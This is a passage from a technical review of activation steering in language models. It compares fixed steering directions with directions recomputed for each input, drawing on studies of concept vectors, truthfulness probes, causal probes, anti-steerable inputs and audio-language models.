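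Across the other relations and models, function vectors had the larger effect when the formats matched, while concept vectors had smaller effects that changed less with the source format. Opiełka and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities after steering with vectors from matching and non-matching formats. It was lower for concept vectors than for function vectors, and the gap was widest for multiple choice.

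Concept vectors had very little effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation, so they seem to strengthen a relation already present rather than introduce one. That limits their use as fixed directions, since people often use steering to produce behaviour the prompt doesn't suggest. If a system always uses one format, a direction from that format is the stronger choice.

### General and specific directions for truthfulness

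The same trade-off appears within a single concept. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers to separate true from false statements in Llama 3.3 70B. The statements covered five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fictional worlds, and ethics. A classifier trained on one kind worked well on the others but did little better than chance on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user.

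When the researchers trained one classifier on all the kinds of truth together, it worked on all of them, including sycophantic lies. Truthfulness therefore has a general direction, which training on a single kind had failed to find. After removing several general directions from the activations, the researchers could still find directions that worked for one kind of truth and not for the others, so the model has both general and specific directions.

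Steering with the specific directions made the model more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, whereas steering with the general direction made performance slightly worse. As with concept vectors, the direction that generalized across contexts did not have the most effect on the output.

Ying and colleagues also found that ordinary cosine similarity is an unreliable guide to whether a classifier will transfer. It explained 56% of the variation in transfer between kinds of truth. A version that weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it explained 98%:

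cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) √(bᵀΣb))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. For example, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but if activations have variance 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second, with no correlation, their weighted cosine is (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8. The two classifiers mostly agree because they differ only along the second axis, where the data vary much less.

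This correction suits classification better than steering. Adding a vector moves the activation along every axis, including those where activations normally vary little, and that movement may affect later layers. Two directions with a high weighted cosine therefore classify inputs similarly but may steer the model differently.

### When the direction reverses during a conversation

In the cases so far, a change of context made the direction less suitable, but it can also reverse the sign. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a linear classifier on general yes/no questions to identify factual answers, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They then replayed a prewritten conversation to the model and measured how much higher the factual answer to a question scored than the non-factual one.

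Because the classifier is linear, this margin can be written in terms of the per-input difference d:

(w · h⁺ + b) − (w · h⁻ + b) = w · d

where w is the classifier's direction and b a constant. A negative margin means that the difference points against the fixed direction.

The margin stayed roughly the same throughout for general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, but turned negative for questions about the topic of the conversation. In a conversation about whether the model is conscious, these included "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences). The margin also reversed when the model wrote its own side of the conversation, but a story clearly presented as science fiction had a much weaker effect.

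Lampinen and colleagues included training examples in which the user had told the model to give the opposite answer to every question. This was meant to keep the direction from tracking the answer the model was about to give instead of factuality. The margins still reversed. The researchers suggest that the model takes on a role cued by the conversation.

Only contrast pairs on the conversation's own topic, placed late in the conversation, show that the fixed direction has the wrong sign there. The general questions would not reveal this, nor would collecting more questions outside a conversation, because all of those differences agree.

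### Is the leftover variation noise?

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, studied how context changes a word's activation. In 23 models from six families, they put about 1,000 words into a neutral prompt ("Thinking of the following concept: w.") and into five others, where they asked for the word's category, sensory properties, typical situation, associated feelings or general knowledge. For each word, they subtracted the activation in the neutral prompt from the activation in one of the others.

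They conclude that each word moves in its own direction. The largest principal component, the single axis along which the shifts vary most, accounted for only 7% to 15% of their variance. But principal component analysis normally subtracts the average first, so this figure doesn't measure how large the shared part is. Their other measure, the mean squared angle between a shift and the average direction, is more informative. It was 0.43 to 0.75 (typical angles of 38 to 50 degrees, or cosines of about 0.65 to 0.79), compared with 2.47 for shifts in random directions. The words therefore share a strong common direction, though individual words depart from it substantially.

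Words depart from the common direction in systematic ways. Concrete words strayed less than abstract ones, with correlations of −0.21 to −0.41 in four models. Departures in one model also helped predict those in another. Hu and colleagues set aside 20% of the words and, for each one, used the first model to find words in the other 80% that shifted similarly. They then predicted its shift in the second model from a weighted average of those words' shifts there. Even after they subtracted the average shift, the predictions pointed in roughly the right direction, while predictions with shuffled weights did not.

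Such a prediction would fail if the departures were chance variation in each model, so its success supports the claim that averaging discards real information about the input. The result does not show that this information is useful for steering, because the shifts come from changing the prompt around a word, not from adding or removing a behaviour.

### Separating agreement within a regime from agreement between regimes

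Most of these studies report either how well differences agree within one kind of context or how well a direction carries over to another kind. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, define both measures on the same scale. They call each kind of context a regime, and for the change from two to three, the regimes are handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and rendered spheres.

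For a regime S with n pairs, agreement within the regime is

A(S) = (1/n) Σₖ cos(dₖ, v₋ₖ)

where v₋ₖ is the average of all the differences except dₖ. Leaving out dₖ keeps it from inflating the cosine. Agreement between regimes S and S′ uses the average direction from S and the differences from S′:

A(S → S′) = (1/n′) Σₖ cos(d′ₖ, v_S)

Photographs rarely come in pairs that differ in only one respect, so the researchers matched images of twos with images of threes to minimize the total distance between matched activations. For a baseline, they repeated the calculation with random pairs. A concept is *fragmented* to the extent that its agreement between regimes is indistinguishable from this baseline.

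Sonthalia and colleagues tested 46 image models on ten concepts. Agreement within a regime was above the baseline in 99.1% of tests, but agreement between regimes was above it in only 52.2%. The between-regime figure varied by concept: 99.3% for dog to horse, 94.6% for young to old, 46.9% for two to three and 18.3% for dry to wet. They suggest that a concept transfers when the visual cue stays the same. For example, wrinkles show age on both faces and hands, but three dots look nothing like a handwritten 3. Some of the failures may only reflect small samples, since attributes such as dryness had just 30 images for each state in each regime.

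Passing the test shows only that two regimes' directions have something in common, not that they are the same. Dividing the agreement between regimes by the agreement within the regime under test gives a better estimate of how similar the directions are. Noise in the single differences lowers both figures by about the same factor, so the ratio approximates the cosine between the two regimes' average directions. The table shows this ratio for the change from two to three in three of the models.

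| Model | Within dots | Within spheres | Dots → spheres | Spheres → dots | Estimated cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| CLIP | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| SigLIP | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.71 |

The ratio is nearly the same in both directions (0.29/0.72 = 0.40 and 0.21/0.51 = 0.41 for CLIP), as it should be if the noise cancels. CLIP passed the test for every pair of number regimes, but its directions for dots and spheres are far from identical.

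CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text, which may help them connect different pictures of the same number. For all ten concepts, models with higher agreement within regimes also tended to have higher agreement between regimes. The percentages describe image models and may not hold for language models. The measure needs only contrast pairs from more than one kind of context, so it can be used on both.

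### Which concepts have a constant direction

Broad emotional and moral contrasts come closest to having a constant direction. The contrast between comforting and tormenting had a format agreement of 0.97 to 0.98 in all three model families that Scherbakov and colleagues compared. In the image models, the changes from dog to horse and from young to old also carried over between nearly all regimes.

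Truthfulness and relations between words have consistent directions only within a type of context, as do numbers in many image models. For these concepts, one stored direction for each type of context may be enough if the system can recognise the type. Truthfulness needs particular care because a conversation can reverse the sign of the difference between true and false statements on its own topic without affecting other topics.

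Some behaviours have no coherent direction even within one format. For the behaviours that steered worst in the multiple-choice tests, the differences were scattered and steering moved about half of the inputs the wrong way. "One day later" also has no single direction in models that arrange the days of the week in a circle, because the step points a different way from each day. Recomputing the direction for each input could help with the days, since each step is well defined. It is less promising where differences are scattered for no known reason, because one input's difference may be no closer to a useful direction than the average is.

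A concept can belong to different groups in different models, as the number example shows, so it is worth measuring before choosing a method:

1. Collect contrast pairs from each type of context in which the system will run, including different formats, topics and points in a conversation.
2. Compute the agreement within each type, leaving out each difference in turn.
3. Compute the agreement between types and divide it by the agreement within the type under test.
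4. Steer held-out inputs of each type with that type's own direction and with the direction from another type, and count how many move the wrong way.

The ratio in step 3 matters more than the raw cosines. Suppose one concept has an agreement of 0.30 within types and 0.28 between them, while another has 0.60 and 0.12. The first has noisier differences, but its ratio of 0.93 suggests one direction for all types. The second is much more consistent within each type, but it probably needs a separate direction for each because its ratio is only 0.20.

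Checks that take less work can show which concepts deserve this effort. Scherbakov and colleagues built directions from only eight stories per side and tested how well they classified other stories. The resulting ranking of concepts correlated at 0.77 to 0.82 with how well directions from large samples agreed. For concepts tied to particular words, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes a test that needs no training. It applies the model's final scoring step to the direction and checks whether the result favours those words. This predicted which concepts could be steered, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. Neither check compares types of context, so neither can replace steps 3 and 4.

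If the measurements conflict, the result of step 4 should take precedence. A low ratio alone doesn't justify extra directions, as the seven prompt formats show. A high ratio also doesn't guarantee that one direction is enough, because averages of per-input differences don't measure the directions that work best locally. Shafran and Geva found that these locally best directions for the same concept mostly had cosines below 0.2 between contexts.

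## Does the most effective direction change with the context?

Per-input differences show how a model's activations differ between texts with and without a concept. They don't show what the model will write if someone adds a vector to those activations, because that also depends on how the later layers respond. The two are related, since Braun found that steering is more reliable for behaviours whose per-input differences agree more in direction. But even if all the differences pointed the same way, the best vector to add could still change with the context. Shafran and Geva therefore measured effects directly, by working out which small change to each activation would most raise the probability of words that express a concept.

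### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

Let p be the model's probabilities for the next token, and let r be a list with a 1 for every token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other token. For refusal, the tokens marked 1 might include "cannot" and "won't". The concept's total probability is P = r · p.

Adding a small vector v to an activation changes the logits by about Jv. Here J is the Jacobian, a table of how fast each logit changes as each entry of the activation changes. It depends on the activation, so the same v can change the logits differently in different contexts. The concept's probability then changes by approximately

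ΔP ≈ Cov_p(r, Jv)

where Cov_p is the covariance across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability. Every covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

ΔP ≈ σ_p(Jv) × σ_p(r) × Corr_p(r, Jv)

Shafran and Geva call these three factors capacity, responsiveness and alignment:

- **Capacity**, σ_p(Jv), measures how much v changes the output at all. It is zero if v raises every logit equally, because the probabilities then stay the same.
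- **Responsiveness**, σ_p(r), measures how easily the concept's probability can move in this context. Because r contains only 0s and 1s, it equals √(P(1 − P)). It peaks at 0.5 when P is 50% and falls to 0.1 when P is 1%.
- **Alignment**, Corr_p(r, Jv), measures whether v raises the concept's tokens relative to the others. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that v suppresses the concept.

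Suppose a model's next token can only be "cannot" (20% probability), "Sure" (50%) or "The" (30%), and only "cannot" expresses refusal. The table shows three vectors with different effects on the logits.

| Change in logits ("cannot", "Sure", "The") | Capacity | Responsiveness | Alignment | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.16 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.10 |
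| (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0.4 | – | 0 |

The second vector has the most capacity, but it makes refusal less likely because it promotes "Sure". The products are rates of change, so they are accurate only for small steps.

### How much the effects vary between contexts

Shafran and Geva tested Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust and geographic locations. GPT-4.1-mini completed 304 short openings, such as "The main takeaway is", once neutrally and once for each concept. In r, a 1 marks each token that appeared only in the concept's own completions. This defines a concept only roughly, because some of those tokens will be incidental.

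Capacity was concentrated in very few directions, and these changed with the context. In a typical context, sensitivity was spread over the equivalent of about 23 to 47 directions, depending on the model, or around 1% of the dimensions available. An ordinary difference-of-means direction had 90% more capacity than a random one and 26% more than the direction used by a linear classifier trained to detect the concept.

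Responsiveness was measured by which tokens gained probability under steering. While the text remained fluent, about 94.5% of the gain went to tokens already in the model's top 2.5% before steering. Random directions gave the same pattern, so the context, rather than the choice of vector, seems to limit which tokens steering can promote.

The locally best direction for a concept is the one with the highest alignment, meaning it raises the concept's probability most for a given overall change in the output. This direction was computed at up to 16 positions in each of eight neutral texts. For the same concept, the directions were nearly perpendicular between contexts in early layers. They became more similar in later layers, but in most models their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2.

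Vectors with low cosine similarity could still have the same effect, so Shafran and Geva also took the best direction from one context and measured its alignment in another. In early layers, the transferred direction had less than 10% of the alignment of the second context's own best direction. In later layers, it had at most 40%.

In a final experiment, the researchers measured all three factors together on 16,000 passages of web text. They added the concept's difference-of-means direction, which was the same for every passage, at one of the last eight tokens of each passage. They compared cases in the top and bottom quarters for each factor. Low capacity alone cut the effect by 84% and low responsiveness alone by 95%, while low alignment could reverse it. When all three were low, steering had essentially no effect.

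This is strong evidence that a fixed direction works much better in some contexts than in others. It is weaker evidence for recomputing the direction, because responsiveness doesn't depend on v. If the model gives refusal words almost no probability at the current token, any small vector will have little effect, even one computed for that input. But a new direction can improve alignment, and low alignment did the most damage because it could make steering suppress the concept.

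Choosing which token to steer can also help, even if the direction stays the same. In one example, the researchers added a fixed direction for "green" at different tokens of the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". The direction's alignment was 0.14 at the last token and 0.88 at the word "green". Although the last token had the higher capacity, steering at "green" had a first-order effect 3.2 times as large.

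They then used the product of the three factors to choose a quarter of the positions at each step of generation, and added the same fixed direction only there. This raised the steering score by an average of 44% compared with choosing positions at random, and beat random choice in 19 of 20 combinations of model and layer. But the method needs new derivatives at every step, so it loses much of the speed advantage of a fixed direction.

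### When a fixed vector helps despite conflicting gradients

A fixed direction may still work despite the low cosines. The gradient g of the concept's probability P points in the direction that raises P fastest per unit of vector length. To first order, adding a vector v changes P by g · v. Suppose three contexts have the gradients (1, 3, 0), (1, −3, 0) and (1, 0, 3). The first two have a cosine of −0.8, so they point in almost opposite directions. The table shows the effects of three vectors of length 1 as percentages of the best possible effect in each context.

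| Context's gradient | Its own best direction | Direction borrowed from the first context | Fixed direction (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3, 0) | 100% | 100% | 32% |
| (1, −3, 0) | 100% | −80% | 32% |
| (1, 0, 3) | 100% | 10% | 32% |

The fixed vector helps in all three contexts because their gradients share a first entry of 1. Its effect is 1 in each, while the best possible effect is √10, or about 3.16. A direction taken from one context also includes that context's second and third entries, which are useless or harmful in the other contexts.

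Shafran and Geva tested borrowed directions, which correspond to the third column, but not directions pooled over many contexts. Pooling can match the individual directions much better. If many directions of length 1 have an average cosine of c with one another, their mean has an average cosine of √c with them. For c = 0.2, that is 0.45, compared with 0.2 for a borrowed direction. The pooled direction can still point the wrong way in some contexts.

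The cosines also don't show that the gradients conflict, because the locally best directions in their study are gradients corrected for capacity, and this correction enlarges entries to which the model barely responds. Suppose the later layers respond ten times as strongly to the first entry of an activation as to the second, and two contexts have gradients (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). These gradients have a cosine of 0.98, but the corrected directions, (1, 10) and (1, −10), have a cosine of −0.98.

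Critics of fixed directions can reply that 32% is a poor result. A fixed direction would need an α about 3.2 times as large to match the local directions in the example, and large strengths damage the text. Recomputing may therefore be more efficient even where a fixed direction always helps. Recomputing becomes necessary when the gradients cancel, as (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0) do, because no single vector can help in both contexts. The hallucination test that required "yes" for some images and "no" for others was one such case.

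Recomputing also requires a good estimate of the local direction. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) compared two kinds of steering vector on 30 prompts, with the goal of making Gemma-2-2B produce German. For each prompt, the researchers found a suffix that made the model do this and recorded how the suffix changed the activations. They then removed the suffix and added either that prompt's recorded change or the average of all 30. At a strength of 2, the average worked on 80% of the prompts and the individual changes on 63%. At a strength of 1, the figures were 67% and 50%. Each gap is only five prompts, but both favour the average, even though each individual change came from the same prompt it was used to steer.

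Averaging gradients can also produce a fixed direction from causal measurements. *Activation Flow* (2026) describes a method by Picozzi that averages the gradient over four prompts, corrects it for the model's sensitivity and applies the result to eight unseen prompts.

Local estimates of the causal effect of steering can be very noisy at useful steering strengths. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) steered answers about climate policy towards values such as social justice. They considered a correction based on how a judge's ratings responded to steering, but the standard deviation of the estimated response across questions was 11.8 times its mean. They treated this variation as noise and used a correction based only on the angles between the steering directions. Some of the variation may reflect real differences between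 questions, but an estimate this unstable is of little use for choosing a separate vector for each question.

### Causal probes are a better fixed direction

Shafran and Geva themselves propose a fixed direction for better steering. They start with a linear probe, a classifier that separates activations for text with and without a concept, and use its weights as the steering direction. These weights can steer poorly because a probe can detect a concept through activation entries that later layers ignore.

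A *causal probe* avoids this by staying within directions that affect the output. Shafran and Geva measure the model's sensitivity at many positions in the training texts, average the measurements and keep the 128 directions with the most capacity. They train the classifier as usual, but after each step they remove any part of its weights outside those directions. After training, the probe's direction is the same for every input.

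The tests used 16 neutral openings and a score that combined how well the text expressed the concept with how fluent it was. The causal probes' median improvement over ordinary probes was 118% for Gemma, 57% for Qwen, 23% for Mistral and 17% for Llama. Their accuracy at detecting the concept was only slightly lower, at 90.4% compared with 93.8%. However, ordinary probes are a weak baseline, and causal probes often did no better than the difference of means, so the gains show only that causal measurements can improve a poor fixed direction.

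These generation tests compared fixed directions with one another, but not with a locally best direction recomputed at every token. That comparison would have been the most direct test of the dispute. The locally best directions are also specific to the next token. For a geographic concept, the best direction after "She lives in" may promote country names, while the best direction after "a small" may promote "coastal". A vector that promotes geography in general could help in both places without being the best in either.

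Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, also improved a fixed direction by measuring the model's sensitivity, but they did almost the reverse. They took an averaged vector and removed its 15 sharpest directions, those along which a small change in the steering vector causes a large change in the loss for a chosen target word. The cleaned vector had a cosine above 0.974 with the original in typical settings, yet it steered better in all 25 tests of open-ended writing. Steering with the sharp part alone moved behaviour the wrong way on 53% to 100% of inputs, depending on the model, task and layer.

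The main term in Azizi and colleagues' measure of sharpness is the same matrix that Shafran and Geva use for capacity, averaged over inputs. One method keeps the 128 most sensitive directions, while the other discards the top 15. Both could be right if the few most sensitive directions have erratic effects and the next hundred or so are more dependable. Shafran and Geva's results partly fit this explanation, because allowing more directions kept improving the probes in some models. But the two methods also started from different vectors, and Azizi and colleagues estimated sharpness from only 12 prompts.

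Cosine similarity doesn't reliably show whether two steering vectors have the same effect. Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.97 can steer a model differently if the model is very sensitive to the small difference between them.

### Different vectors with the same effect

The opposite can also happen. Suppose the later layers ignore the second entry of an activation. The vectors (1, 5) and (1, −5) then have exactly the same effect, although their cosine is −0.92. More generally, if Jv₀ = 0, then

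J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

so adding v₀ changes nothing to first order. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, use this argument to prove that behaviour alone can't identify a steering vector. Whenever there is a direction that the later layers ignore, infinitely many vectors have the same first-order effect. A low cosine between two vectors therefore need not mean that they do different things, and a vector that produces honesty need not be *the* direction for honesty.

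The proof concerns one Jacobian at a time, but J changes with the context. A component that has no effect in one context may have an effect in another, so two vectors are interchangeable across all inputs only if the difference between them has no effect in any context. This limits how far the proof applies to Shafran and Geva's results. Borrowed directions lost most of their alignment in their new contexts, so the low cosines in that case did accompany different effects.

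Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested five traits, including formality and politeness, on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They added a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to each steering vector and had classifiers score the resulting text. On average, the scores changed by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, which is negligible by convention. They also compared averaged vectors with vectors from principal component analysis. The cosine similarity between the two kinds ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the trait scores of the text they produced never differed by more than 0.27 standard deviations.

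The evidence is weaker than the proof. The scores would also be similar if neither vector had much effect. When the added vector was as long as the steering vector, it moved Qwen's logits 85% to 105% as far as steering did, so the output changed considerably in ways that the trait classifiers didn't detect. Venkatesh and Kurapath used the activations for 200 prompts to estimate how many directions the model ignores, but those activations can vary in at most 199 directions out of thousands. A direction in which they don't vary may still affect the output, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not verify that the later layers ignore it.

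Other experiments suggest that how well one vector can substitute for another depends on the model. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports replacing the vector for a word task with others of the same length. In Llama, the task's own vector had a normalised effect of 0.82, while the replacements had effects between −0.32 and 0.09. In Qwen, the task's own vector scored 0.54, three vectors built for other purposes scored 0.61 to 0.67, and a random vector scored 0.18. A vector's success in Qwen is therefore poor evidence that its direction represents the intended task.

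The choice of vector still matters. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tested averaged directions in 109 settings and found a mean gain of 0.124 in the intended behaviour. The mean gain was close to zero for random vectors of equal length, vectors built from shuffled labels, and vectors that disturbed unrelated prompts as much as the averaged directions did.

Different vectors can also have the same effect because they share a component, which may be why the seven prompt formats steered about equally well. Even perpendicular vectors can all partly align with one useful direction. If there are n of them, each can have a cosine of up to 1/√n with that direction, so 100 vectors could each have a cosine of 0.1. Each would work at a high enough strength but would have its own side effects.

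Activations at different layers can encode the same concept along different axes, so a low cosine between steering vectors from different layers is weak evidence about whether the concept has a constant direction at either layer. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) contains an apparent example of a direction changing with context that can be explained this way. It reports on vectors meant to make a model's written reasoning reflect what drives its answers. In Gemma-3 12B, a vector trained on one set of questions had a low cosine with vectors trained on other sets, yet it still worked on one of those sets. Each vector's layer was chosen separately, and this one came from layer 3, so a difference in layers is a simpler explanation for the low cosine than a change in context.

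### Which concepts fit a single direction

So far the question has been whether the context changes the effect of a vector. Concepts also differ in how much their effects depend on context at all. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* explains its simple test for steerability by assuming that the model's readout is approximately linear:

C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

Here C converts an activation into scores for words, h is the activation, and d is the steering direction. The last term, C(d), doesn't depend on h, so the direction adds the same scores in every context. The test predicts well which concepts are easy to steer, which suggests this constant part matters a lot for concepts tied to particular words. But these results compare concepts, so they don't show which inputs will respond to steering.

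Jafari and colleagues compared many more kinds of concept. They took 150 instructions about a response, from writing in Korean to arguing like a debate opponent, and computed two directions for each in six models. One was the ordinary averaged direction of Contrastive Activation Addition. The other was the average change in the last layer's activation when MetaSteer, whose effect can vary with the prompt, applied the same concept. For each concept c, they calculated

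s_c = cos(v_c, E[d(x, c)])

where v_c is the averaged direction, d(x, c) is the change that MetaSteer makes on prompt x, and E is the average over prompts.

The cosines were higher for concepts that change the whole response in one way, such as writing in Chinese, Japanese or Korean, or including a JSON object, than for concepts that depend on what the response is about, such as contrasting two viewpoints or using words like "however" to contrast points. This makes sense because a response can be in Korean whatever its topic, but the viewpoints it contrasts have to fit the question.

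The grouping is only approximate. The group Jafari and colleagues label "argumentative framing" also includes writing exactly two sentences and adding a hyperlink, which concern format. Agreement varied between models.

s_c compares two averages. A low value shows that MetaSteer and the ordinary direction move activations differently, but as Jafari and colleagues note, MetaSteer could still be using another fixed direction for every prompt. The value can also be high when MetaSteer's changes differ greatly between prompts, if those differences cancel in the average. Comparing d(x, c) between prompts would show whether the changes vary with the context. Replacing each change with the average, and checking how much worse the model then argues both sides of a question, would show whether that variation is useful.

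## Which approach fails on fewer inputs?

A steering direction can strengthen a behaviour on average and still weaken it on many individual inputs. Tan and colleagues were the first to measure this effect on each input. They computed a fixed direction for each of 40 multiple-choice datasets in two models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. On several datasets, steering weakened the intended behaviour on almost half of the questions.

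Recomputing the direction for each input might avoid such failures, but the comparisons so far don't show that it does, because most report only average scores.

### Steerability as a slope

Most of the questions came from Model-Written Evaluations, a collection of tests that a language model wrote, with 1,000 questions for each trait. Tan and colleagues used 40% of each dataset to compute the direction, 10% to choose settings such as the layer, and the rest for testing. They recorded m, the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. They measured m at seven steering strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope of this line is the *steerability*:

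s = Σ α m(α) / Σ α²

The formula is simple because the strengths are symmetric around zero. A dataset's steerability uses the average m over all its questions, but one can also compute a slope for each question. A question with a negative slope is called anti-steerable.

A model can still prefer the intended answer on an anti-steerable question, for example if steering at a strength of 1 lowers m from 2 to 1.5. If about 50% of questions are anti-steerable, steering could be having strong effects in both directions, or almost no effect, with small changes that are negative about half the time. In some datasets, Tan and colleagues found two separate clusters of slopes, one of them negative, which is evidence of strong effects in both directions.

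The slope also ignores the value of m before steering. Tan and colleagues tested whether a direction still works when the user or system prompt asks for more or less of the behaviour. Steerability under the original and changed prompts had a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, although steering was weaker on average after the change. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) objects that the added instructions name the trait, so they shift m before any steering without changing the slope. Suppose m is 3α − 2 with one prompt and 3α + 1 with another. The slope is 3 for both, but at a strength of 0.5 the model prefers the unwanted answer with the first prompt (m = −0.5) and the wanted one with the second (m = 2.5). The slope is still a common measure, and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) uses it unchanged.

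### How an answer letter can reverse the effect

Part of the variation between questions came from the format of the answers. Tan and colleagues randomised whether A or B marked the answer that showed the behaviour, so the difference between the letters should cancel out of the average direction. Yet on many datasets, steering worked better when the wanted answer had a particular letter, such as B for corrigibility and A for a dataset about the model's awareness of being a language model. Where the answers were "Yes" and "No", steering towards "Yes" was usually easier.

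In a simple model, this can reverse the effect on half of the questions. Suppose adding the vector raises m by 1 because of the concept and also raises the logit of A relative to B by 2, whatever the two answers mean.

| Wanted answer | Effect of the concept | Effect of the letter | Change in m |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| B | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| Average | +1 | 0 | +1 |

The average effect is positive and due entirely to the concept, but steering pushes the model away from the wanted answer on every question where that answer is B. Balancing the training data doesn't prevent this, because Tan and colleagues had already balanced theirs. Correcting the model's general preference for one letter doesn't help either, because that changes m by the same amount with and without steering.

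In some datasets, the letter and the Yes/No wording explained much of the variation between questions. In others, they left most of it unexplained, so format can't be the only cause of anti-steerable inputs.

This bias also makes multiple-choice questions a poor test of recomputed directions. If the contrast pair for a question ends in its two answer letters, the difference computed for that input includes the direction from the unwanted letter to the wanted one. Adding it pushes the model towards the wanted letter and should remove most reversals, but only because whoever built the pair already knew which letter was wanted.

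### What later work has confirmed

Braun and colleagues confirmed the finding on 36 datasets, where steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all questions. They used one of the same models and similar questions, so their result doesn't show that the finding holds in other settings.

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three other methods, including function vectors, on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Many models improved little or got worse. This is indirect evidence, because not all of these methods add a difference of activations, but it suggests caution about Tan and colleagues' conclusion that steerability depends mostly on the dataset. They inferred this from a rank correlation of 0.77 across datasets between steerability in two models, and two models are too few to establish it.

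A direction can also be wrong for nearly all inputs at once. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) studied directions in single attention heads of three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Some directions separated text with a concept from text without it very well, yet adding them made the model express the concept less. To find these inverted directions without generating text, they steered one head and recorded the activations of later heads that also detect the concept. Ordinary directions made the later activations more like those produced by text with the concept, while inverted directions made them less like those. Reversing the sign of the inverted directions improved Inference-Time Intervention, which steers many heads at once, in 27 of 30 experiments, with gains of 0.9% to 138%.

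Reversing the sign keeps the direction the same for every input, but it works only when the original direction steers most inputs the wrong way. If a direction fails on a third of inputs, reversing its sign makes it fail on the other two thirds. Recomputing the direction for each input probably wouldn't help with an inverted head, because each input's own difference also points from text without the concept to text with it, and that direction suppresses the concept in an inverted head.

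### Which failures recomputing could prevent

In *Steering Vector Fields for Context-Aware Inference-Time Control in Large Language Models*, Li, Li and Huang (2026) attribute reversed effects to the assumption that one direction suits every context. They therefore let the direction depend on the activation. They train a function that scores how strongly an activation expresses the concept, then steer along its gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. Their explanation fits the finding that low alignment can make a fixed direction suppress its own concept.

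But if all inputs need the same direction, recomputing it only adds the noise of a single contrast pair, which should weaken steering more often than reverse it. Suppose the right direction v has length 1 and the noise in one pair has length 3. Even if all the noise fell within 30 directions, about as many as Shafran and Geva found models to be sensitive to, its component along v would have a standard deviation of 3/√30, or about 0.55. It would outweigh v and reverse the steering on only about 3% of inputs, and almost never if the noise were spread over thousands of dimensions. The rest of the noise still disturbs the model in other ways, which limits how far one can increase α.

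Changing only the strength can also reduce reversals, but the evidence depends on the method used to choose it. Becker, Chu and Lao (2026), in *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference*, keep one stored direction per concept and draw several candidate strengths for each prompt from a bell-shaped distribution. The distribution's centre and width depend on how similar the prompt's concept vector is to the stored direction. They measure the change in logit difference at each candidate strength to find the best one. This improved the logit difference on just over 77% of prompts.

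Becker and colleagues report a figure close to the share of anti-steerable inputs, which is unusual for an adaptive method. But they choose the steering strength with the same measure they use to judge success. If the candidate strengths include negative values, the procedure can also turn a reversal into a success by changing the sign. For small steps, one of the two signs always helps unless the vector has no effect, so choosing the sign this way requires knowing which answer is wanted.

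### The comparison in audio-language models

The audio study by Ieong and colleagues compares the two approaches most directly, using the same cue to reason step by step for both recomputed and fixed directions. The average gains over the cue alone were 1.9 percentage points for the recomputed direction, 1.4 for the fixed direction from speech and 2.5 for the fixed direction from text.

These differences are too small to rank the methods. Ieong and colleagues give no error bars, but their percentages are consistent with 948 test questions for each model: 100 in college mathematics, 270 in high-school mathematics, 378 in elementary mathematics and 200 in science. If two methods give different outcomes on 10% to 15% of the questions, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of 1.0 to 1.3 points for one model, and of 0.5 to 0.6 points for an average over four models with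 independent errors. The recomputed direction's average gain is 0.5 points larger than the speech direction's and 0.6 points smaller than the text direction's, so chance could explain both gaps.

No method was safer than the others across subjects, either. Each of the three methods scored below the cue alone in six of the 16 combinations of four models and four sets of questions. The largest losses were in college mathematics. Recomputing lowered Qwen2.5's accuracy from 65% to 56%, while the fixed directions left it at 65% and 64%. On Audio Flamingo 3, recomputing and the fixed text direction both lowered accuracy from 27.4% to 20%. With only 100 questions, even a nine-point drop is weak evidence.

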